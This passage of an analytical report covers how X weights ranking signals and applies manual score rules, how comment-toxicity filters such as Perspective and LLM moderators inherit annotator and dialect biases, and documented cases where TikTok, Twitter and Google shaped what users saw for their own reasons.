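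A single weight is weak evidence of what designers care about. Better evidence comes from changing a weight and seeing which posts move, as Facebook did with the angry reaction, or from comparing the same weight over time. Twitter and X both weighted a like at 0.5 and a repost at 1, so the fall in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 probably reflects a real change in priorities, though the newer model may also produce higher probabilities for replies than the old one did.

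X's formula now also rewards pausing on a post, which Narayanan was glad to see Twitter ignore. The prediction of whether a user will linger has a weight of zero, but each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to the post's score. Taken at face value, ten predicted seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like, though the true ratio depends on how the model scales its predictions.

### Rules that apply after the sum

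The August code contains many rules that people devised, although X describes the system as being without "most heuristics". Several of these rules change the scores after the software has added up the predictions, and JOPR gives the numbers.

X's formula lets an author's first post keep its full score, while the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. If one account has four posts that would each score 1.00, someone else's post with a score of 0.35 will appear above the fourth. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, so they need a starting score a third higher to rank level with posts from accounts the user follows. X applies the same reduction to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows, which favours people who write original posts over those who mainly reply or repost.

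X can help a small account by moving one post up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed of 35, if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen the post. By December, according to Mick, accounts with up to 50,000 followers could get this kind of boost. That limit includes accounts that are already fairly well known, so X had changed its view of who needs help, or at least of how many accounts should get it.

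X also filters out posts more strictly when they come from authors the reader doesn't follow. Following an author exempts their posts from 26 checks, some of which use classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also catch more innocent posts. The reasoning is that wrongly hiding a recommendation does little harm, while hiding a followed author's post deprives readers of something they asked for. As a result, a post can reach its author's followers and nobody else, and the author could reasonably feel "shadowbanned" without having broken any rule.

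After ranking posts, X's software sorts them into those that are safe for brands to appear beside and those that are not. It can then move ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only next to safe ones. This step relies on a judgement about what advertisers will accept rather than a prediction about the user, so a post about a war may change position even if the user would like to read it.

People at X chose these numbers; they are not outputs of the transformer. The decision to let a stranger's post keep 75% of its score, rather than 50% or 100%, could easily have a larger effect on which posts people see than a modest change to the model.

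### A formula that keeps changing

The August weights were out of date within weeks. Mick tracked the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December, and described it as getting harsher. It did grow in absolute terms, but X had also raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so one "not interested" offset 86 likes of equal probability in August and only 79 in December. The penalty had become milder relative to likes but harsher relative to copying a link, which was still worth 20, so whether X now cares more about annoying people depends on the comparison.

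X's frequent releases make this kind of tracking possible, and no other platform covered here offers anything similar. X said that the August release made its published code 10 to 15 times larger. Its product head, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reprints part of that interview, and commenters there objected that nobody outside X can confirm that the published code is the code X runs. One expected the general code to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull on a live system. Published weights also wouldn't reveal an exception for one account, such as the boost that Twitter's engineers reportedly gave Musk's posts.

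These doubts are fair, but the release still has some value. Faking hundreds of files that fit together and updating them every week or so would take a lot of work. Secret switches are a more realistic worry, and Mick found a case where the public code stops before the last switch.

### How publishers respond

People who post for a living use these formulas to decide what to post. Four days after X released its weights, Hutchinson passed on advice about what to post. By the end of the month, Houghton (2026) had explained to musicians, in *X Opens Algorithm*, how "reply loops", links and video uploaded directly to X affect the promotion of their music. PostEverywhere gave similar advice based on the 2023 weights, telling its readers that one real exchange in which the author replies counts for more than many likes.

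If enough people follow such advice, replies stop being a good sign that a post interested anyone. X published the reward for replies in August. On 19 November, it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, initially switched off. A December release added a lookup of these labels for the top 200 posts a user might see. X says that predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of a post with the reply label. Mick thinks this is probably already in force but can't confirm it, because the final switch isn't in the public code. X has not said that the advice columns were the reason for this exception.

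In 2023, Narayanan didn't think the risk of gaming justified keeping ranking formulas secret, since platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking more resistant to it. Publishers can also adapt to a formula they haven't seen. Facebook never meant to publish its point values, but publishers could still see which of their posts did well. In 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its new ranking was rewarding divisive material and putting pressure on publishers to produce more of it. Peretti wasn't neutral, since BuzzFeed depended heavily on traffic from Facebook, but a publisher has little to gain by telling a platform that bad content does well.

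Nieman Lab mentions a 2019 report which found that Facebook's new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Both could have happened without any editor changing what they published, because the formula would have picked different articles from the same supply. To show that publishers adapted to the ranking, researchers have to look at everything the publishers posted, including posts that didn't spread.

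The evidence here is thinner and less consistent. When Facebook demoted sensational health stories, publishers moved to sensational crime stories. But Lischka and Garz reported a negative result in their study of news outlets' use of clickbait. Editors also consider things besides the feed, such as their reputation with readers who come to them directly, and an established newspaper may have more to lose from a clickbait headline than it could gain in reach.

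*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents an economic model of a feedback loop in which users' behaviour changes a post's ranking and the ranking changes what later users see and do. In the model, misinformation and polarisation increase when the platform gives more weight to likes or reshares. The model can't show how large this effect is on any real platform, but it gives a reason to doubt that a platform could make its feed healthier just by moving weight from replies to likes, as the example of the puppy and the cyclists might suggest.

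Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about ranked feeds rightly ask whether a feed changes its readers but overlook how ranking changes writers. In Clementson's view, writers learn which posts spread, and over time this alters the information available to everyone. The paper is a commentary with no new data, but if it's right, the usual experiments miss this effect. When researchers give some users a chronological feed for three months, everyone who posts is still competing under the old formula. If that formula has made posts angrier, the angrier posts appear in both feeds, so comparing the two groups of readers won't reveal the change. Testing the idea would require records of what the same accounts posted before and after a change such as Facebook's in 2018, with similar accounts that don't rely on the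 platform for comparison.

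## Whose judgements do automatic comment filters apply?

A comment filter has to learn from people who label comments as abusive or not, whereas a ranking model can learn from users' clicks. The filter then applies those people's judgements to millions of comments they never saw. The best-documented case is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score from 0 to 1. In June 2017, according to the news site OODA Loop, the New York Times announced that Perspective would let it open comments on most of its articles by the end of the year. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vox Media and the comment-software company OpenWeb also used Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

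Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and less demand for a standalone tool. Many sites are replacing it with large language models, which need a written policy but can still inherit some of Perspective's problems.

### How a filter is made

Building a comment filter starts with defining what it should catch. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe an early model they built at Jigsaw. They called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. This definition prioritises keeping people in the conversation. A courteous argument that women should not vote may not be toxic in this sense, though many sites would want to remove it. The definition also assumes that toxicity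 drives people away, but the same comment may repel some readers and hold the attention of others. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

Next, paid annotators read a sample of comments and mark the toxic ones. The early model's sample contained 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but its instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either one. For example, they could mark "Wrong again, read the source" as toxic because it is a bit rude, even though it would probably not make anyone leave.

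Several people usually rate each comment, and the engineers average their ratings or take a majority vote. Suppose ten annotators read a joke about immigrants, and only the three who are immigrants find it toxic. The average is 0.3, and the majority label is "not toxic". Both results would be the same if those three annotators had nothing in common.

The engineers then train a classifier to reproduce the labels from the text. Perspective gets no information about who wrote a comment, whom it is addressed to or what came before it, so banter between friends and an insult from a stranger get the same score if the words are the same.

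Finally, the website picks a threshold score and decides how to use it. It can delete comments above the threshold automatically, hold them for a moderator, or send a moderator only the comments that score near it. Jigsaw advised against full automation. The right threshold also depends on how common toxic comments are on the site, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Taken literally, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic on a site where half of all comments are. On a site where only 5% are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 7 to 57, or a chance of about 11%.

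The standard could also change even if the website changed nothing. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time and did not offer numbered versions that users could stick to. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a large set of sentence openings used for testing language models, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. A site that had kept its threshold at 0.7 throughout would have become more lenient.

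### Identity words and dialect

The first versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon's team traced this to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test sample, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic, and the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

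To remedy this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly. They tested the change on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, which they generated by filling templates with different identities. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It rose from 0.952 to 0.960, whereas adding the same number of random passages gave 0.946. On ordinary comments, AUC hardly changed.

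This was a modest gain on very simple sentences. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) followed up with real comments and found that a later version of the model had improved on short comments for most identities. But it also found more bias with real comments than with the templates, and the models still tended to overrate the toxicity of harmless comments that discussed identity.

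The annotators had not mislabelled the comments containing "gay", but the sample was unbalanced, so Jigsaw could fix the problem by adding data. Dialect is harder because the labels themselves may be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both sentences as harmless.

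Sap's team trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English associated with white users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. The first classifier's overall accuracy hid this disparity, because it was higher for tweets in African American English (94.3%) than for the others (87.5%). Annotators had marked most of the tweets in the first collection as offensive, so a classifier could apply that label far too often and still be right most of the time.

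Those error rates assume that the annotators were right. To check, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of ratings said that the tweet could offend somebody. That fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same, so some of the original ratings must have depended on what people assumed, or failed to consider, about the writer. The problem extends beyond one group of annotators. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all of them flagged African American English at substantially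 higher rates.

Annotators' ratings vary with their beliefs as well as their knowledge. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), those who reported more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English, according to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings better than other annotators' ratings.

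The classifier's ratings may resemble those of people who don't object to veiled racism only because it fails to detect such racism for technical reasons. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that Jigsaw hired racist annotators. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders can measure the resemblance but can't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments caused it.

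### What unequal errors cost

Suppose two groups of users each post 10,000 comments on a news site, and 500 of each group's comments are abusive. The site's filter scores every comment and deletes those above a single threshold. It deletes 400 abusive comments from each group, but also 2% of group A's harmless comments and 4% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments deleted | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
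| Harmless comments deleted | 190 of 9,500 | 380 of 9,500 |
| All deletions | 590 | 780 |
| Share of deletions that were right | 68% | 51% |

The filter is 97% accurate for group A and 95% accurate for group B, but nearly half of the comments it deletes from group B are harmless. A member of group B who complains about a deletion is right about half the time.

The site could raise the threshold for group B until it wrongly deleted only 190 comments there too. It would then catch less abuse, perhaps 300 comments instead of 400, and the targets of that abuse might also belong to group B. The site would also have to know which group each commenter belongs to. Somebody would still have to decide which kind of equality matters most, because even with equal error rates, the share of deletions that are right can differ between groups. If only 200 of group B's comments were abusive, and the filter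 made errors at the same rates as for group A, just 45% of its deletions in group B would be right, because there would be less abuse to find.

Real filters can differ far more than this. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services during 2024. In a collection of fairly long reader comments, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones and missed 20.9% of the hateful ones. In a collection of mostly machine-written statements that imply hatred without slurs, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A separate moderation service from Google instead flagged too many harmless statements. Of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 harmless ones.

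Perspective's trouble with implied hatred came partly from the threshold. Its AUC on those statements was 0.83, which means it usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one, but most of the hateful statements scored below the threshold. The services also shared errors that changing the threshold would not fix. They tended to flag people arguing against hate speech, as well as *reclaimed slurs*, which are insults that members of a group have adopted and use among themselves.

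### Changing who judges

If annotators' backgrounds affect the labels, one remedy is to recruit different annotators. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) estimated what this would achieve, using 16,221 Americans' ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comment, a woman had an estimated 33% chance of wanting it removed, compared with 30% for a man. The chance was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and lowest for white respondents.

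Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these people. For each comment, the simulation picked one team member who had rated it and followed that person's decision. They measured how much of the toxicity perceived by men and women was removed. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity perceived by women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team with the same mix of gender, age and education as Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, removed 15.0% of the toxicity that men perceived and 12.1% of what women perceived. A team that matched the US population removed 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women.

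Matching the moderation team to the population did not help every group equally. Black users got the smallest reductions of any racial group under all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users caught up with others only when they made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators had to agree. A small group is still outvoted on a panel that represents it fairly, as the three immigrants were over the joke.

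The simulation counts the toxicity that removal eliminates but subtracts nothing for harmless comments lost, so a team that deleted everything would get a perfect score. This matters for any site thinking of copying the simulation. The respondents also gave their own opinions, and asking them to apply a site's rules might have narrowed the differences between them. Still, the study makes it hard to treat recruitment as purely administrative.

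### Languages the builders know less well

Perspective covered 18 languages, but the same score could mean different things in each. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite findings that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At almost any threshold, a site using both languages would remove the English insult and leave the Hindi one.

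A company may also have no classifier for a language. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR's September 2022 report found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and left up too much Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects, and likely to repeat the mistakes of reviewers who did not know the dialect well.

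BSR found unintentional bias that affected Palestinians' ability to speak, but no intentional bias against either group. Some of the difference came from Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which relies on American lists of terrorist groups and therefore affects Palestinians more. But Meta also chose which languages to build classifiers for first, and whatever its reasons, that choice left people who were attacked in Hebrew with less protection.

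### Filters that read a written policy

A site that uses a language model can write its rules in ordinary words instead of relying on annotators to label comments. The model then assesses whether each comment follows those rules. Discourse, which makes software for online communities, says in its support forum that its customers already use a language-model tool that can do Perspective's job and adapt to each community. A site can change its rules in a few minutes, whereas changing how Perspective scores toxicity would have required a new set of labels.

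If a site publishes its policy, users and researchers can also check whether the model follows it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) did this with 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, comes with a public list of 14 hazards, and its definition of hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people. A slur that friends use affectionately does neither, but the model put both reclaimed and hostile uses mostly under hate. Because the definition is public, anyone can see that the model is misapplying it, whereas with Perspective it would have been hard to tell whether the definition or the labels were to blame.

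None of the eight systems tested agreed well with the communities. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, and almost all scored below 0 on the slur against Black people. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for 59% of posts. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o and moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Another system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post.

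The test put the models at some disadvantage. The researchers asked annotators to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a filter usually can't know from the post. WildGuard was designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now several generations old. But better instructions did not reliably help, and they made Llama 3 and another model less accurate. Google's ShieldGemma improved a lot when the researchers added that reclaimed language was allowed, but Chance and Chang attributed this to the model flagging less in general. It had not become better at telling reclaimed uses from abusive ones, and it was more likely to miss real abuse.

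A policy's wording can matter too. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) compared several ways of writing the same rules and found that accuracy on hate speech was about five percentage points higher with a version written like instructions for annotators. Two sites with the same rules, worded differently, could therefore delete different comments.

Language models have not solved the dialect problem either. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven collections of posts, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers still wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard English. Mentioning the dialect to the models raised the rate, whereas it had lowered the rate for human annotators in 2019. One possible reason is that some developers, including Google, used Perspective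 to remove "toxic" text from their language models' training data. This would have removed a disproportionate amount of African American English, leaving the models with fewer examples of its ordinary use.

Errors also vary with the group a comment targets. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) swapped the group named in otherwise identical hateful statements. Two language models missed the statements about women more often than those about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

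### Do the models take political sides?

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups, including political ones. Each hateful sentence appeared once for every group. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.417. The service from Mistral, a French company, gave them 0.970 and 0.943 respectively.

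The two companies' scores can't be compared directly because each company uses its own scale. OpenAI's service seems to flag content above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. The gap between each company's Christian and "woke" scores is more informative. It is large for OpenAI and tiny for Mistral, which suggests that the companies disagree about whether a political label deserves the same protection as a religion. OpenAI's hate policy lists religion among the protected characteristics but not political views, so the service may only be applying that policy. A conservative who saw the Christian score and a progressive who saw the "woke" score would probably describe OpenAI's bias in opposite terms.

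The systems differed even more on praise. For positive sentences about white nationalists, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave about 0.02. Both scores are defensible, Mistral's if hate speech includes praise for a hateful movement and OpenAI's if it has to attack someone. Each service's false positive rate therefore depends on which definition the tester considers correct.

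An operator can also introduce a political slant through the prompt. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told six models to adopt invented personalities with strong political views and then judge harmful content. The personalities barely changed overall accuracy, but they affected how readily the models flagged content, and judgements of political material tended to favour the assigned side. A company that checked only overall accuracy could miss this. Selvaganapathy and Nasim, in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that models with more safety training were less influenced by political personalities than "uncensored" ones and were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%).

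Tests of chatbots' political opinions are weaker evidence about moderation. In a Washington Post test reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning argument in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. A model that argues for higher taxes could still treat insults to both parties alike. To test this, a researcher would have to swap the parties in otherwise identical comments and see whether the model's moderation decisions change.

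### One standard or many?

If someone's comment is removed from one site but stays up on another only because the two sites bought different software, that person has reason to complain. Fasching and Lelkes want shared benchmarks that would require systems to apply consistent thresholds across groups. A common standard would make moderation more predictable and let outsiders compare companies. It could also protect small groups from a hostile local majority. In the theoretical model in *Spiral of Silence* (2025), moderation that relies on users' flags can penalise views that are merely unpopular with the dominant group, and even moderation that removes only toxic posts can put ideological minorities at a disadvantage.

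A common standard has to be based on somebody's judgements. If it comes from averaged labels, it will have the same weakness as Chen and Lee's representative panel, but on every site at once. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want future tools to preserve disagreement. A score would show how far people agree about a comment, and the documentation would record which groups saw it differently. For the joke about immigrants, such a tool would report that all three immigrants found it toxic and none of the other seven did. The site's operators would still have to choose whose judgement to follow, but they would be aware of the choice. This approach is expensive because it needs more annotators for each comment, and it requires collecting sensitive information about them. It could also encourage engineers to treat each group as if its members all thought alike.

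Letting communities set their own thresholds is simpler, and Perspective always allowed it. A forum for cancer patients might hold comments scoring above 0.4 for a moderator, and a boxing forum only those above 0.9. But a threshold only changes how strict a filter is. If the classifier scores a harmless sentence in African American English at 0.95, even the boxing forum will hold it, and a threshold high enough to let it through would let most abuse through too. A written policy gives a community more control because the community can define what counts as abuse, though Chance and Chang's results suggest that models may not apply the policy's distinctions.

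These approaches are partly compatible. Communities could write their own policies and choose their own thresholds, then run the filter on a shared set of comments and publish the error rates for each dialect, language and target group. Users could then see how many harmless comments a site was willing to remove to catch one more abusive one, and who had probably written them. The shared comments would also need labels, and every site's published error rates would depend on who labelled them.

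## When have companies' own preferences changed what was shown?

TikTok, Twitter and Google have each changed what people saw because of what the company or its owner wanted, not because of how users behaved. Similar claims about Facebook are harder to settle. The evidence that a company had a rule serving its own preferences is often much stronger than the evidence that the rule made much difference. Internal documents and code are the best evidence of what staff intended, but finding out what people saw requires measurement. Allegations are the weakest evidence unless something else supports them.

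Some of these rules were exceptions for particular accounts or sites. Others applied to everyone, but it was easy to predict who would lose.

| Case | Evidence of the rule | Evidence of the effect | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's limits on disabled, poor and "ugly" users (2019) | Internal documents, partly admitted | Almost none | Uniform, plus a list of 24 accounts |
| TikTok's withheld safeguard (2022) | Internal document | One user's viewing record | Exception for a control group |
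| Boost to Musk's posts (2023) | Staff and internal documents, denied by Musk | Measurement | Exception for one account |
| Boost to paying subscribers (2023) | Code | One study found none | Uniform |
| Slowed links on X (2023) | Measurement | Delay measured, lost readers not | Exception for certain sites |
| Google's shopping service (EU decision 2017) | Documents and data, upheld in court | Measurement | Uniform, with an exemption for Google |
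| Facebook's Trending Topics (2016) | Allegation, disputed | None | Alleged exceptions |
| Meta's reduction of politics (2021–2025) | Company announcements | Press report of internal data | Uniform |

### TikTok's rules on appearance, poverty and disability

In 2019, TikTok told its moderators to limit the reach of videos by people with disabilities. The German site Netzpolitik revealed the instructions that December in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*. Moderators marked such videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where they were uploaded. For a German user, this cut the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million.

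A stricter rule covered people TikTok considered especially vulnerable, including those with autism, Down syndrome or a "facial disfigurement". Their videos got the tag "Auto R" after 6,000 to 10,000 views, and dropped out of the For You feed after a certain number of views. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether somebody in a 15-second video was autistic, so they probably often guessed wrong. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got the tag whatever they contained. Some were simply fat, and a striking number had a rainbow flag in their profile or described themselves as gay, lesbian or non-binary.

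TikTok admitted to the disability rule and called it a "blunt and temporary policy" against bullying, Business Insider reported. That motive is believable, because the instructions appeared under a heading about cyberbullying. But a 21-year-old woman on the list who posted dance videos told Netzpolitik that she had coped with hateful comments and didn't want this protection. Staff had also objected to the policy, but managers in China had dismissed their objections.

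The moderation rules in a second leak, in March 2020, are harder to explain as protecting users. The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* included instructions to keep videos out of the For You feed if the person had an "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks" or "too many wrinkles". Moderators also had to keep out videos filmed in slums or run-down houses, and to look for cracks in the wall. The instructions did not mention bullying. Their stated reason was that such videos could "decrease the short-term new user retention rate". TikTok's spokesperson, Josh Gartner, nevertheless called the rules an early attempt to prevent bullying and said they were no longer in use when the Intercept obtained them. The Intercept's sources said TikTok had used them until at least late 2019.

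This is the clearest evidence of intent in these cases, because TikTok wrote down its motive along with the rule. If new users disliked these videos, they would have skipped them, and the ranking model would have learned to show fewer. TikTok could argue that it was only anticipating users' tastes, but it needed a rule only because it didn't want to wait for the model to learn them, or to find out whether new users did dislike the videos.

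A separate set of rules for livestreams also suggests what TikTok prioritised. Degrading people for their disability or skin colour carried a one-month suspension, while promoting TikTok's competitors could lead to a permanent ban. Gartner said most of the livestream rules were no longer in use or seemed never to have been in place. Neither leak included figures on how many videos lost their audience.

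### A safeguard that TikTok withheld

According to a document that came to light in August 2026, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from repeatedly showing people harmful subjects. To test the change, it left about 10% of users without it as a control group. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok's safety experiment*, puts the number of these users in the United States at 15 million.

Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, was one of the users from whom TikTok withheld safety features. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes TikTok's confidential review of his account, which Bloomberg had obtained. Nasca had viewed more than 7,500 videos in two weeks. 73% of them had themes of sadness or personal struggles, and 10% broke TikTok's rules on suicide and self-harm. The reviewers wrote that the protections "did not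 take effect on this user by design".

A control group is the usual way to test whether a safeguard works, so using one doesn't prove that TikTok was indifferent to users' safety. The dispute is over what TikTok wanted to learn. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, accused the company of testing whether protecting people would hurt its revenue, and gave it until 1 September to answer 13 questions. The review is strong evidence that TikTok deliberately withheld the safeguard, but it can't show what would have happened if Nasca had had it.

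### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

During the Super Bowl in February 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk flew back to the San Francisco area that night to demand an explanation. Musk's deputies told engineers they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it.

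By Monday afternoon, Twitter had new code that multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. It also exempted them from several filters, including the one that stops a single account from flooding the feed. A post that would normally score 0.33, like the puppy photo in the earlier example, would now score 330, far above any other post a user was likely to be shown. Engineers called this a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk. Twitter lowered the factor after complaints, though Platformer reported that a boost remained.

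Platformer, a technology newsletter, based its article on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee" (Fortune, 2023). In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he said that six months of likes and views, relative to followers, disproved the claim. He also said a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary posts.

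*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) used public data to compare views of Musk's posts with their level in the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February, the running average rose to about four standard deviations above that level, while views of Biden's posts showed no such rise. The chance that a view would lead to a like stayed about the same, so Musk's posts had not become more appealing.

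These figures fit a boost, but they don't rule out the bug. A bug that promoted replies would help someone who replies constantly much more than it would help a president, so Biden's account is a poor comparison. Platformer also reported that some engineers thought Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have, which somewhat supports the idea that Twitter was correcting an error. But correcting an error wouldn't require a multiplier for one account. The evidence for that multiplier comes from Platformer's reporting, not the view counts.

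Milli, Carroll and colleagues happened to be recording users' feeds that month for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), collecting each user's ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. Musk's account gained more from ranking than any other, by a wide margin. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the feeds of 376 of those users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Ranking added no other account to even half as many users' feeds, and the president's official account fell from 74 feeds to 68.

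In the ranked feed, accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted also reached an average of 1.5 more of the 376 users than similar accounts did. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the sample and 28 of the left-leaning ones, compared with about 48 and 55 expected by chance. His attention may not have caused the extra reach, because he may have tended to reply to accounts that were already spreading. If it did, boosting one person's account could also increase the reach of accounts that person interacts with.

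The extra exposure provoked a backlash against Musk. Gravino and colleagues found that posts with the hashtag #BlockElon increased more than tenfold. Engineers had already suspected that blocks and mutes were one reason for his falling reach.

Musk's posts came under similar suspicion during the 2024 US election campaign. Graham and Andrejevic, of the Queensland University of Technology and Monash University, found that, starting in July, views of his posts rose by 138%, likes by 186% and reposts by 238%. Tech Policy Press described the findings as preliminary. Unlike in 2023, likes grew faster than views, resulting in about 20% more likes per view. Musk endorsed Donald Trump that July, and a more enthusiastic audience could explain much of the increase without any change to the code.

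### The "author_is_elon" label

When Twitter published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, readers soon found a label called "author_is_elon", alongside labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". During a public call that day, a Twitter engineer said that the labels only collected statistics, so that staff could check whether a product change favoured one group over another. If so, the label is not evidence that Twitter boosted Musk's tweets. Musk said he had not known about the label until then. *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) quotes him as saying "I don't think it's weird", but the machine transcript in *The Algorithm goes open source* (dagelf, 2023) has "I think it's weird".

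The engineer's explanation is probably true, though limited. Anil Dash, a technology executive who criticized the code release, told Fortune that the labels probably had a boring explanation. An expert quoted by Leibniz-HBI has since said that the old code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, but a label used to count posts does not raise their scores.

The counts could still have influenced the ranking indirectly. CSMaP points out that Twitter fed them into the system it had used to decide whether to launch new features. Engineers who had recently heard that their jobs depended on Musk's reach would have had a reason to drop any change that reduced it. Nobody has shown that they did. Twitter soon deleted the labels from the public code.

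### Paying for reach

Twitter openly favoured its paying subscribers. According to CSMaP, its 2023 code boosted subscribers' posts fourfold for their followers and twofold for everyone else. The first change an outsider proposed to the published code was to reduce these boosts.

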